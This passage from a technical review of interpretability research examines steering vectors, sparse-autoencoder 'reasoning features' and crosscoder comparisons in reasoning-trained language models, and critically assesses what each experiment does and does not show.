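A contrast on identical text avoids most of these problems. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3 models, which have a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode where the prompt already contains an empty thinking region. They took answers the model had written in non-thinking mode and ran the model on them twice, once after the empty region and once after only an opening tag. Every token of the answer is the same in both runs, so vocabulary and subject cancel.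 The resulting direction represents how an open thinking region changes the model's processing of a given text. But the text is always in the style of an answer, so the direction may not represent what happens when the model thinks.

Zhu and colleagues also have causal evidence that this contrast matters. Reinforcement learning in the non-thinking mode had raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME problems from 17% to 43%. They built an eight-dimensional subspace from the average difference between the two runs and the seven further directions in which the token-by-token differences varied most. As the trained model generated text, they replaced the components of its activations in this subspace with the original model's values for the same tokens. This removed 75% of the accuracy gain. The result applies to the whole subspace, and the average difference alone might account for much less.

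### The swap test

The study of the distilled Llama model tested steering with text placed in the wrong region. For each of 300 new maths prompts, the researchers generated up to 100 tokens of thinking and up to 100 tokens of an immediate answer. They then put the thinking where an answer belonged and the answer inside an open thinking region, and measured the probability the model assigned to each text.

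A text y normally has a lower log-probability in the wrong context than in its own. If the direction controls the mode, steering the model in the wrong context should make up the loss. The score is the share of the gap that steering closes:

closure = [log p(y | wrong context, steered) − log p(y | wrong context)] / [log p(y | own context) − log p(y | wrong context)]

A closure score of 0 means steering had no effect, and 1 means the steered model assigned the misplaced text the same probability as it would have in the text's original context. For example, if the gap is 50 units and steering recovers 20, the score is 0.4.

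Steering at a single layer closed at most about 0.4 of the gap when it pushed an answering context towards thinking, and about 0.1 when it pushed a thinking context towards answering. These are the best results across all layers and steering strengths, and the strengths were chosen on the same prompts, so the figures are more likely to overstate the effect than understate it. The paper reports no random direction for comparison. An arbitrary vector probably wouldn't close 0.4 of the gap, but 0.1 is harder to distinguish from the benefit of searching over many settings.

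The effect may be partial because steering one layer leaves the tags in the text, so later layers can still attend to them and restore the original mode. This would fit the researchers' observation that steering layers 15 to 19 together was more reliable. With that intervention, the model wrote exploratory text in the answer region and tidy lists in the thinking region. But the researchers judged these outputs by reading examples and did not systematically test steering several layers at once.

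The swap test measures whether the model predicts thinking-style or answer-style text. Even a closure of 1 would show only that steering controls the mode of writing, not that it controls reasoning or that steering towards thinking makes the model better at solving problems.

### A switch that worked only on short prompts

The researchers also looked for the component that produces the shift. They used two nearly identical prompts, one ending with an open thinking region and the other with an empty, closed one. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from one prompt to the other, at the final line break, and measured how far each copy moved the activation after the last layer.

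On short maths prompts, one attention head in layer 2 accounted for almost the entire shift. The head switched between two tokens, attending either to the special token at the start of the text or, once the thinking region had closed, to the line break after the closing tag. Because the activation at the starting token is the same for every prompt, the researchers could compute the head's output for each of the two tokens and use the results as a "reason" vector and an "answer" vector that should work on any prompt.

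The vectors showed promise on short prompts but had no apparent effect on longer ones, where the attention head's dominance also disappeared. The researchers concluded that they had found no clean on-off switch. Even on short prompts, the head's effect on behaviour is unclear, because the copying experiment measured distance in activation space, some of which may not affect the output.

A result can look consistent when all the prompts share the property it depends on. Testing the head on another hundred short maths questions would probably have confirmed its role, because nearly all of them would have had about the same length and format. Prompts need to vary in length, subject and format before anyone calls a component a switch. At most, this head is a switch for short maths prompts in one model. In Qwen3, Zhu and colleagues found a small set of heads, rather than one, that read the empty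 thinking region and keep the model in its non-thinking mode. The shift produced by reinforcement learning passed through the same heads.

### From thinking to particular behaviours

Within the thinking region, a model restates the problem, makes deductions, recalls facts and sometimes abandons an approach, so a single thinking direction averages over very different activities. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for a separate direction for each behaviour. They used 300 tasks in ten categories (500 tasks in a later version), and GPT-4o sorted the models' sentences into six behaviours: initializing, deduction, adding knowledge, testing examples, estimating uncertainty and backtracking. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations on its sentences, including the token just before each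 one, and subtracted the average over the whole dataset. They steered with four of these vectors on 50 new tasks, leaving out initializing and deduction because ordinary models do these about as often as thinking models do. Adding a vector generally made its behaviour more common, and subtracting it made it less common. However, GPT-4o made some mistakes in labelling the sentences, and it also judged the effects of steering.

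### A backtracking direction from the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, investigated whether the distilled model had learned backtracking from scratch or had built it from something already present in its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. The distilled model wrote reasoning for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where the model backtracked. Ward and colleagues then ran both the base and distilled models on this text and computed a difference of means from each model's activations.

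Ward and colleagues recorded the activations before the backtracking began. The most effective window was about 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking sentence, which usually covers the beginning of the previous sentence. (In a shorter summary, they describe it as five tokens long, starting 12 tokens before.) This keeps the word "Wait" out of the average, so the vector can't simply be the activation for that word. The vector may still reflect wording that tends to come before a change of approach, such as an expression of doubt.

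The vectors worked best around layer 10 of 32. When Ward and colleagues added the base model's vector to the distilled model's activations, the distilled model produced many more backtracking words, and its own vector worked about equally well. Neither vector made the base model backtrack at any strength they tried. The two vectors had a cosine of about 0.74, so slightly more than half of each one's squared length lies along the other's direction.

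Without steering, the distilled model backtracks in fewer than 2% of its sentences. For steered text, Ward and colleagues plot the share of words that are "wait" or "hmm" instead of the share of sentences that backtrack, and the two measures can differ. To check the keyword "wait", they had GPT-4o label whether sentences backtrack. It labelled 63% of the sentences containing the keyword as backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the strongest steering they checked. When Ward and colleagues read sentences with the keyword themselves, they counted about 83% as true backtracking. GPT-4o's figures were lower partly because it had labelled some true backtracking as something else, such as uncertainty. The increase in backtracking is therefore real, but the word counts probably overstate it under strong steering.

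The keyword measure is less reliable for the base model. The distilled model learned to write "Wait" when it reconsiders, but the base model had no such training and might change its approach without using the word. The measured rate of zero is therefore strong evidence that the vector doesn't make the base model write like a reasoning model, but weaker evidence that the base model never reconsiders.

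### Ruling out simpler explanations

Ward and colleagues compared the vector with five other interventions on the distilled model:

- adding the average activation
- adding random noise
- scaling up the existing activation
- adding a vector for deduction
- adding a vector for restating the problem

The backtracking vector produced "wait" far more often than any of these. Random noise also made the word slightly more frequent while leaving the text coherent, so a small increase would have been weak evidence for any direction.

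Ward and colleagues also tested whether the vector simply makes the word "wait" more likely. They used the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the matrix that turns final activations into next-token scores, to estimate which words the vector would promote if no later layer changed it. The base model's layer-10 vector did not promote "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers promoted these words more but steered the model less effectively. The layer-10 vector must therefore work through computation in later layers of the distilled model. This doesn't establish that it represents an abstract concept, and their tests of whether it represents uncertainty were inconclusive.

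The direction was a poor detector of backtracking. In ordinary text from the distilled model, activations often had a positive component along it when no backtracking followed, and the model sometimes backtracked when the component was absent. Many of the directions in earlier sections separated two sets of inputs almost perfectly, but there was little evidence that they affected behaviour. For this direction, the evidence of an effect on behaviour is much stronger than the evidence that it can be used to detect that behaviour. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several signals that jointly trigger backtracking, which would also explain why small amounts of steering had little effect.

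In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) found more such signals in the same pair of models. They trained a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns a shared dictionary for two models, and estimated how much each of its 32,768 features raised or lowered the probability of "wait". They examined the 50 features that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most. Steering different features on one question about prime numbers made the model restart, recall unrelated facts, express uncertainty or conclude. Because these examples come from a single question, they are better evidence that many features can affect what happens around "wait" than that each feature has a fixed role.

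### Load-bearing in one model but not in its relative

The same vector made one model backtrack but left the other's backtracking rate at zero, although the two models share an architecture and most of what they learned. This is the clearest evidence so far that a direction can cause a behavior in one model but not in a closely related one. Reading the activations would not have revealed this, because both models contained a similar direction and differed in how their later layers used it.

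The evidence is still incomplete by the definition used here, because Ward and colleagues did not ablate the direction or establish that the effective strengths stay within the range the model produces by itself. An experimenter could fill this gap by ablating the direction in the distilled model and counting how often the model still backtracks. If several signals trigger backtracking, the rate might fall only slightly.

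Ward and colleagues conclude that reasoning training repurposed a representation the base model already had. Venhoff and colleagues (2025) later tested how much of a reasoning model's ability they could recover from its base model, in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. The base model wrote the text. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's activations to choose a behaviour, then triggered it in the base model with a trained steering vector. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, the method closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between base and reasoning model. On GSM8K, it closed none of the gap between Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 45.6%, and its distilled version, which scored 94.3%. The steered base model scored 44.0%.

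The failure is compatible with Ward and colleagues' result. Llama-3.1-8B may already have a signal that a line of reasoning is failing, but lack the later computation that uses this signal to change approach productively. Distillation would then have added that computation, and "repurposed" would describe only the signal. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that a different vector might have worked for this pair, and that their method may have failed to find it.

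Liu and Sreedhar report a similar failure with directions for cognitive biases such as framing in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*. One of their comparisons was between the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and the same distilled model, and a direction that controlled the first did not transfer cleanly to the second. However, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that steering vectors found by training often keep part of their effect in closely related models. A direction's role in one model is therefore a reason to test it in a related model, but does not show that it plays the same role there.

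### How reasoning splits into several directions

When researchers name behaviours more finely, they usually find directions that are nearly perpendicular. Most of Venhoff and colleagues' behaviour vectors had low cosines with one another, and they interpret this as evidence of distinct mechanisms. But their method makes low cosines likely. Suppose behaviour c covers a share p꜀ of the tokens and has average activation μ꜀, and every token belongs to one behaviour. The overall average is then μ = Σ p꜀μ꜀, so

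Σ p꜀(μ꜀ − μ) = 0

Subtracting the overall average removes whatever the behaviours share, so the behaviour vectors sum to zero when weighted by how common each behaviour is, and they can't all point in similar directions. If six behaviours were equally common, and equally far from the overall average and from one another, every cosine between their vectors would be −0.2. Low cosines are therefore weak evidence for separate mechanisms. The moderately positive cosine between uncertainty and backtracking is more informative, because it appears despite the subtraction.

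*Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that most pairs of vectors for different types of logical reasoning have cosines near zero, and concludes that models represent these types in largely separate directions. Random directions would also have cosines near zero, so evidence from steering is more useful.

In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied the points where a reasoning model proposes an answer and then either accepts it or keeps going. Their commitment direction is the average activation at the last proposal in a response minus the average at earlier ones. For the confidence direction, at each proposal they inserted a sentence asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, then compared activations for high ratings with those for low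 ones.

In the layers where confidence steering worked best, the two directions had an average cosine of 0.028. The table gives the effect of the best direction of each kind in three 32-billion-parameter models, measured as the difference between steering forwards and backwards. The first two columns give the change in the probability that the next token is a backtracking word, and the last two the change in the confidence rating.

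| Model | Backtracking: commitment direction | Backtracking: confidence direction | Rating: commitment direction | Rating: confidence direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 0.556 | 0.585 | 1.08 | 4.72 |
| Qwen3 | 0.641 | 0.645 | 1.22 | 4.29 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.814 | 0.744 | 0.56 | 6.09 |

Both directions strongly affect backtracking, but only the confidence direction has a large effect on the rating. If the two were estimates of one underlying direction, they should have affected the rating similarly. Their logit lens results also differed. In Olmo 3, the confidence direction promoted words such as "flawless" and suppressed words such as "questionable". The commitment direction promoted the start of the closing tag and suppressed words that continue the reasoning, so it may act more directly on the choice of the next token.

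Cheng and colleagues also tested the confidence direction on longer outputs, steering the models continuously after an intermediate proposal at the best strength for each model. Pushing towards confidence shortened the rest of the response by an average of 1,323 tokens, and pushing away lengthened it by 2,511, with little loss of accuracy. As in Ward and colleagues' study, however, a direction that steers a behaviour can predict poorly when that behaviour occurs. Steering along the confidence direction worked in the distilled Qwen model, but projections onto it did not correlate with whether the model accepted its answer.

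"Backtracking" is a broad label. Cheng and colleagues found that 84 to 89% of responses contained only one distinct answer, although the models proposed it five to nine times on average. Many sentences that begin with "Wait" therefore lead the model back to the same answer, and a contrast that groups them with real changes of approach averages over both. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, argue that reasoning behaviours overlap too much for predefined labels to capture them well. They trained a sparse autoencoder on unlabelled reasoning steps and used labels only afterwards to interpret it. The features for reflection, in which a model re-examines earlier steps, overlapped considerably with those for backtracking, but both were easier to tell apart from the rest. The number of reasoning directions a search finds therefore depends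 partly on how many behaviours the researcher has named.

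## Reasoning features picked from a sparse autoencoder, and attempts to refute them

Researchers can also use a contrast to select entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and they often call these entries reasoning features. The name is disputed because chain-of-thought text contains words such as "wait" and "therefore" much more often than ordinary text does. A feature that detected only one of those words would also do well in the contrast.

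### Ranking features by Cohen's d

An SAE gives each feature one value per token, so the first step is to reduce these to one value per text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, take the feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. They then compare reasoning and non-reasoning texts by Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages in units of standard deviation:

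d = (average maximum on reasoning texts − average maximum on other texts) / s

Here s² is the pooled variance, which is the average of the two sets' variances when the sets are the same size. Suppose a feature's highest activations are 1, 5, 5 and 5 on four reasoning texts and 0, 0, 0 and 4 on four ordinary ones. The averages are 4 and 1, and both sets have a variance of 4, so s = 2 and d = (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Each text's score is its highest activation, so a single token determines it. Each 5 could come from one occurrence of the word "wait", and the 4 from a sentence about waiting for a bus.

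Ma and colleagues ranked all the features in each SAE this way and kept the top 100. Their reasoning texts came from s1K, 1,000 hard maths problems with chains of thought, and General Inquiry CoT, questions and answers from many fields. Their ordinary texts came from the Pile, a large collection of general text. They split all the texts into 64-token pieces.

In the main experiments, the average d of the top 100 features was between 0.68 and 1.04. These are medium to large effects by convention, but the features are weak classifiers. Ranking features by AUROC instead in one Gemma model gave a top 100 with an average of 0.667, which means a typical candidate scored higher on a random reasoning text than on a random ordinary one only two times out of three. The candidates also depended on the dataset. In six Gemma configurations, s1K and General Inquiry CoT shared 11 to 32 of their top 100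 features. Two random sets of 100 from these dictionaries of 16,384 features would share fewer than one on average, so chance doesn't explain the overlap, but most candidates were still specific to one kind of reasoning text.

### ReasonScore

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, made the strongest case for reasoning features. They used the same distilled Llama model as Ward and colleagues' backtracking study, with an SAE of 65,536 features at layer 19. They contrasted tokens near certain words with all other tokens. To choose the words, they found those that were much more frequent in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in standard solutions to the same problems, removed those that are common in books, and selected ten that they associate with uncertainty, reflection and exploration.

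Their score for feature i is

ReasonScoreᵢ = nᵢ · Hᵢ^0.7 − oᵢ

nᵢ is the feature's share of all feature activity near the ten words, from two tokens before each word to three tokens after, and oᵢ is its share everywhere else. Hᵢ measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the ten words, from 0 for a single word to 1 for all ten equally. A feature that is active near only one of the words has H = 0 and can't get a positive score. A feature that is equally active near two has H = log 2 / log 10 ≈ 0.30 and keeps 43% of its first term. The score therefore excludes features that detect a single word, but a feature that detected all ten would score as well as one that represented hesitation.

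The top 0.3% of scores gave 200 candidates. Galichin and colleagues kept 46 after inspecting examples of when each was active and which next words it promoted. They steered each one on MATH-500 by adding its dictionary direction at twice the feature's highest observed activation. Nine features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 had little or no negative effect, and eight lowered accuracy by up to four points. They then ran a larger test on the best nine and one feature that shortened the model's reasoning. Without steering, the model scored 53.3% on AIME 2024, 93.2% on MATH-500 and 50.0% on GPQA Diamond. The table shows changes from this baseline for the seven features with reported results. The first number is the change in accuracy in percentage points, and the number in brackets is the change in average reasoning length. Each answer is the majority vote of four responses.

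| Feature steered | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3942 | +3.4 (−10%) | −0.2 (−13%) | −3.5 (−15%) |
| 4395 | +3.4 (+19%) | +2.2 (+5%) | +2.0 (+8%) |
| 16441 | +6.7 (+13%) | +1.8 (+5%) | +4.0 (+5%) |
| 16778 | +3.4 (+14%) | +0.8 (+21%) | +1.0 (+14%) |
| 25953 | +6.7 (+3%) | +1.0 (+8%) | +3.0 (+3%) |
| 46691 | +3.4 (+13%) | +1.0 (+8%) | +4.0 (+1%) |
| 61104 | +13.4 (−3%) | +1.8 (−8%) | +3.0 (−5%) |

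Six features improved accuracy on all three benchmarks, but each gain is small for the size of the test. The rise from 53.3% to 66.7% on AIME is four problems out of 30, and the four-point gains on GPQA Diamond are about one standard error. On MATH-500, the benchmark used to select the features, the largest gain is 2.2 points, about two standard errors. The consistency across features is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all of them are compared with the same unsteered baseline. If that baseline was low by chance, every feature would appear to help. The main results also lack a comparison with random features steered at the same strength.

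Galichin and colleagues conclude that amplifying some of these features prolongs the model's reasoning, and that this is associated with better performance. Amplifying feature 16778 lengthened the reasoning by 14 to 21%. But amplifying feature 61104, which produced the largest gain on AIME, shortened the reasoning on all three benchmarks, so extra text can't explain that gain, if the gain is real.

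They also tested whether the features exist before reasoning training. They trained an SAE on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, then continued training it on other combinations of model and text. They counted a feature as present if some entry in the new dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. None of the 46 features was present in the base model's SAE. After further training on the base model's activations on reasoning traces, 4% were present. After further training with the reasoning model and ordinary text, none were present. When the further training included both the reasoning model and reasoning traces, 51% or 60% were present, depending on the order of training.

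This is evidence against the simplest word-based explanation, because a plain detector of "wait" should have appeared when the base model read traces full of that word. However, a feature can be missing from an SAE's dictionary but still exist in the model. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that their cutoff could miss a feature whose direction rotated during training. In Ward and colleagues' study, the backtracking vectors of the base and distilled models had a cosine of about 0.74, so a slightly larger rotation would have made the base model's version count as absent under this cutoff.

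### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues tested whether features selected by a contrast respond to reasoning or only to its usual wording. They require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

- Reasoning specificity: it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- Non-spurious correlation: it is not active on non-reasoning text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning.
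- Semantic invariance: its activation stays about the same when someone rewords a text without changing its logic.

They included the distilled Llama model, with the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained, but chose candidate features from that SAE by Cohen's d instead of ReasonScore. Their results therefore don't apply directly to the 46 features above.

To test the second criterion, they found the tokens on which each candidate was most active and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They usually inserted three tokens into a 64-token text, either at the start, spread through it or in place of other words. They also inserted pairs and triples of adjacent tokens. They measured the rise in activation by Cohen's d, using 500 texts with the tokens and 500 without, and classified each candidate by its result under the most effective of eight insertion methods. The table gives the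 number of features in each class for some configurations (combinations of model, layer and dataset).

| Model and layer | Dataset | Large effect (d ≥ 0.8) | Medium (0.5–0.8) | Small (0.2–0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | s1K | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | s1K | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Distilled Llama-8B, layer 19 | s1K | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Distilled Llama-8B, layer 19 | General Inquiry CoT | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
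| Gemma-2-2B, a middle layer | s1K | 2 | 18 | 36 | 44 |

In their summary of 22 configurations, Ma and colleagues report that 45 to 90% of candidates became more active after this insertion, but that range covers only the 14 configurations in the main experiments. The range across all 22, including six on additional models and two that ranked features by other measures, is 43 to 96%.

These percentages include small effects. If the activations were normally distributed, a d of 0.2 would mean that a text with the inserted tokens activates the feature more strongly than a text without them only 56% of the time. With 500 texts in each group, such an effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is far from evidence that the feature is a word detector. The effect was large for 23 to 66% of candidates in the main experiments and for at most 8% in the two Gemma 2 models.

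The test also needs a comparison with features chosen without regard to reasoning, which Ma and colleagues do not report. An SAE computes its features from the activation at one token, which depends heavily on what that token is. Almost any feature, whatever it represents, should therefore become more active when the tokens that activate it most are inserted. The results are good evidence that a few words are often enough to activate a candidate, but weaker evidence that these candidates depend on words more than other features do.

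### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write new texts to test the third criterion, semantic invariance. For each feature that had barely responded to inserted tokens, they gave Gemini the most activating tokens and several reasoning texts labeled with the activation at each token. Gemini proposed an explanation of what the feature detects, then wrote two kinds of counterexample. A false positive is a text without reasoning that activates the feature to more than half of its highest value on the reasoning texts. A false negative is a paraphrase of a strongly activating reasoning text on which the activation stays below 5% of that value. Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five attempts at each kind per round, and could stop once it had three successes of each kind.

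One feature in Gemma-3-4B was active on texts where the model narrates a plan, such as dividing four bananas between two friends. One of its false positives begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated." One of its false negatives keeps the banana problem and solution but drops the first-person narration: "With 4 bananas and 2 buddies, division is the necessary operation." According to Gemini's analysis, the feature detects a first-person pronoun combined with words such as "need", "should" and "will".

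Ma and colleagues tested 248 features this way in the main experiments and another 126 with other models and ranking methods. Gemini classified none of them as a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence for 236 of the 248 in the main experiments. Where they report the number of rounds, three quarters of the features needed at most two rounds.

The banana paraphrase is a convincing counterexample because it keeps all of the reasoning. Others are less convincing. Checking tyres in a sensible order is arguably a simple form of reasoning, so a reasoning feature might be correct to activate on it. A clearer false positive, for another feature, begins "First, I need to catch my breath". Some of the paraphrases also lose the reasoning they were supposed to keep. For one feature, the original text is a plan for answering a question about the ethics of AI, but the paraphrase is only a claim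 that the risks are greatest during data collection, so a planning feature should be inactive on it.

Gemini also judged the final results, and Ma and colleagues report no feature that passed. Running the procedure on an SAE feature with a well-established meaning would show whether any feature can survive ten rounds of attempts to refute it. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the result is due to the candidates and how much is due to the difficulty of the test.

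### The small steering study

Ma and colleagues steered the three highest-ranked features of Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, using the same formula and strength as Galichin and colleagues. Accuracy on AIME was 26.7% without steering, and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three features. On GPQA, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%.

The fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is large, although they summarise these results as minimal changes or degradations. A score of 13.6% is also well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the steered model often failed to give a usable answer. Adding a feature at twice its maximum could cause this by damaging the model in general. The study included no random features for comparison and no ablation, so it can't establish whether the model depends on these features. It does show that amplifying a top-ranked feature doesn't necessarily improve reasoning.

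### Why sparsity might favour words

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to pick up cues, which are stable signs of reasoning such as a recurring word. They represent an activation during reasoning as

h = a v₁ + b g

The direction v₁ stands for the cue, and a is its strength. The random vector g stands for whatever differs from one piece of reasoning to another, such as phrasing and the division into steps. It is spread evenly over k − 1 further directions, v₂ to vₖ, and its average squared length is 1 however large k is. All k directions are perpendicular to one another, and the SAE's dictionary consists of exactly these directions. The SAE then describes h by the values z₁ to zₖ that minimise

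‖h − Σ zᵢvᵢ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The second term is the ℓ1 penalty, which grows with the absolute value of each zᵢ. Because the directions are perpendicular, we can find each zᵢ separately. If the coordinate of h along vᵢ is at most λ/2 in absolute value, zᵢ is zero. Otherwise, zᵢ is that coordinate moved λ/2 closer to zero.

The cue is a single coordinate, so it keeps the value a − λ/2 as long as a is larger than λ/2. The variation has a fixed total size, but as k grows, it is divided over more coordinates, each with a typical size of b/√(k − 1). Eventually almost all of them fall below the threshold. The theorem puts a limit on how much of the variation survives:

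E[z₂² + … + zₖ²] ≤ b² √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

Suppose a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, so the threshold is 0.2. The SAE reduces the cue's value from 1 to 0.8, which keeps 64% of its squared length. If the variation occupies four dimensions, each coordinate is typically about 0.5, and the SAE keeps about half of the squared length. If it occupies 100 dimensions, each coordinate is typically about 0.1, and the SAE keeps only about 1% (the theorem's upper bound is 5%). Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest values instead of using a penalty.

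The theorem takes the dictionary as given, but a real SAE learns it. If reasoning comes in recurring types, such as dividing a problem into cases, its variation is not spread evenly, and training could create an entry for each type. The result also assumes that g averages to zero, so the cue is the only thing all the reasoning activations share. If reasoning had a stable direction of its own, the penalty would preserve it for the same reason that it preserves the cue. The theorem therefore proves that sparsity favours what is stable over what varies, but the model assumes that the stable part is a word and the variable part is the reasoning. Ma and colleagues use the model only to motivate their experiments.

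Some evidence suggests that the problem lies partly in looking at one token at a time. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations averaged over 32 to 512 tokens, which gives any single word less weight. After they removed the cue words from texts with backtracking, one of these SAEs still detected 66% of the cases, while two token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5%. This suggests that the model's activations contain information about backtracking that is independent of the cue words, and that token-level SAEs mostly fail to isolate it. The result doesn't show how often the SAE wrongly detected backtracking in texts without it. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) similarly reports that token-level SAE features predicted most properties of a reasoning step about as poorly as simple statistical baselines did.

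### Whether a cue can matter for reasoning

One objection is that the three criteria are too strict. They require a single feature to respond to reasoning in any wording, and a model may have no such feature even if its SAE contains many features that contribute to reasoning. Ma and colleagues accept this and limit their conclusion to individual features selected by activation. They leave open that reasoning is spread over many features, or that some features respond to both a cue and the reasoning. Their contrast was also unusually loose, since maths solutions and general text differ in subject and style as well as in reasoning. Candidates from a contrast on identical text, like Zhu and colleagues', might meet the criteria more often.

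Another objection is that a cue may be part of the reasoning process. Writing "Wait" may help a model start a check that would not otherwise have happened. A feature for "wait" would then take part in reasoning even though it also responds to the word in a sentence about a bus. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) argues for a close connection of this kind, concluding that the model does not have separate modules for reasoning and formatting. Suppressing the most active features from the model's thinking mode severely impaired its mathematical notation and almost eliminated its boxed final answers. But the damage was similar whichever feature was suppressed, which could also happen if suppressing any very active feature disrupts the model's output.

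The most important objection for this report's question is that knowing what activates a feature doesn't establish what the feature does. The feature He and colleagues used to trigger chain of thought may respond partly to a prompt's wording, but it still had a large effect on the answers. Ma and colleagues don't deny that such features can be useful for controlling a model. Their tests are evidence against calling a candidate a "reasoning feature", but the model's reasoning could still depend on a candidate that failed all of them. Testing this would require ablating the candidate and comparing the effect with that of ablating other features, though how much one feature can do also depends on the size of the dictionary.

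### Crosscoder features that recur but fail an ablation test

Reasoning features might be easier to find by comparing a model before and after reasoning training. Researchers can do this with a crosscoder, the kind of two-model sparse autoencoder that Troitskii and colleagues used. Both models read the same text. At each token, the crosscoder computes a single set of feature values x₁, x₂ and so on from both models' activations, then reconstructs each activation with a separate dictionary:

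h_base ≈ Σ xᵢuᵢ and h_tuned ≈ Σ xᵢwᵢ

A feature has one value but two directions, uᵢ in the base model and wᵢ in the tuned one. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) explains how the lengths of these directions indicate which model a feature belongs to. A common score is ‖wᵢ‖ / (‖uᵢ‖ + ‖wᵢ‖), which is 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally and close to 1 for one that seems to exist only in the tuned model.

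In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained on maths by GRPO. They took the features that a score of this kind, ν, marked as specific to one model, retrained the crosscoder from a different random seed, and checked whether the same features recurred. Sparse dictionaries can fail this check. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) cites earlier work in which SAEs trained from different seeds disagreed on most features, and reports the same instability in transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. In a transcoder with about a million features, only about 22,000 also appeared in a second training run.

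The features that Fujisawa and Kondo selected passed the check, and the match did not depend on shared words. They then ablated these features in 100 paired trials and compared the effect with that of random ablations of matched magnitude. Ablating the selected features did not affect the maths task detectably more than the random ablations did.

A hundred trials can't rule out a modest effect. If the two ablations gave different outcomes in 12 of the trials, the split would have to be at least 10 to 2 to be significant at the 5% level, so a real difference of a few percentage points would probably go undetected. Fujisawa and Kondo therefore describe the features as not detectably causal.

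They also ran two controls in which both sides of the crosscoder received activations from the base model. When the activations were identical, none of 12 crosscoders produced any features with a high ν. When each side's activations came from a different half of the data, the crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many high-ν features as in the comparison with the trained model, and these recurred across seeds about as reliably. Because both sides used the same model, these features could only reflect the difference in data and the effect of training the crosscoder to reconstruct unmatched pairs. Recurrence across seeds is therefore evidence that a feature reflects something systematic in the activations, but not that the model needs it for the task.

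Crosscoder features can also look specific to one model when they aren't. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* traces part of the problem to the ℓ1 penalty, which can make a concept seem unique to the tuned model although both models represent it. This often happened with the standard crosscoder in a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, preliminary work at Anthropic by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, found that features exclusive to one model tended to be active on more tokens and to mix several meanings, which makes them harder to interpret.

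Crosscoder features can nevertheless be causal in other settings. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, by Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, uses a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model it compares. It reports a small set of features, specific to the version of Qwen2.5-3B trained by reinforcement learning, that causally mediate the model's ability to call external tools. A few features may be enough to control a tool call because it has a fixed format that the model either produces or doesn't. Solving a maths problem takes many different steps, so there may be no comparably small set of features that controls it.

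## Why a contrast cannot list every direction a model depends on

Controls for length, wording and format help researchers avoid mistaking other directions for reasoning directions, but they don't help find directions that the contrast misses. The contrast misses these directions because it averages activations, so it would miss them even with perfectly matched prompts and unlimited data.

### What the subtraction keeps

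Suppose an activation is a sum of features, h(x) = Σ cₖ(x)vₖ, where vₖ is the direction of feature k and cₖ(x) is how strongly input x activates it. The difference of means is then

r = Σ [average of cₖ on R − average of cₖ on N] vₖ

A feature with the same average on both sets gets a coefficient of zero, however much the model depends on it. The feature may be constant, like the language when every prompt is in English, or it may vary from item to item around the same average, as the result of an intermediate step may do. All the features whose averages differ merge into one vector, in proportions that depend on how far apart the averages are. That distance can have little to do with how much each feature affects the output.

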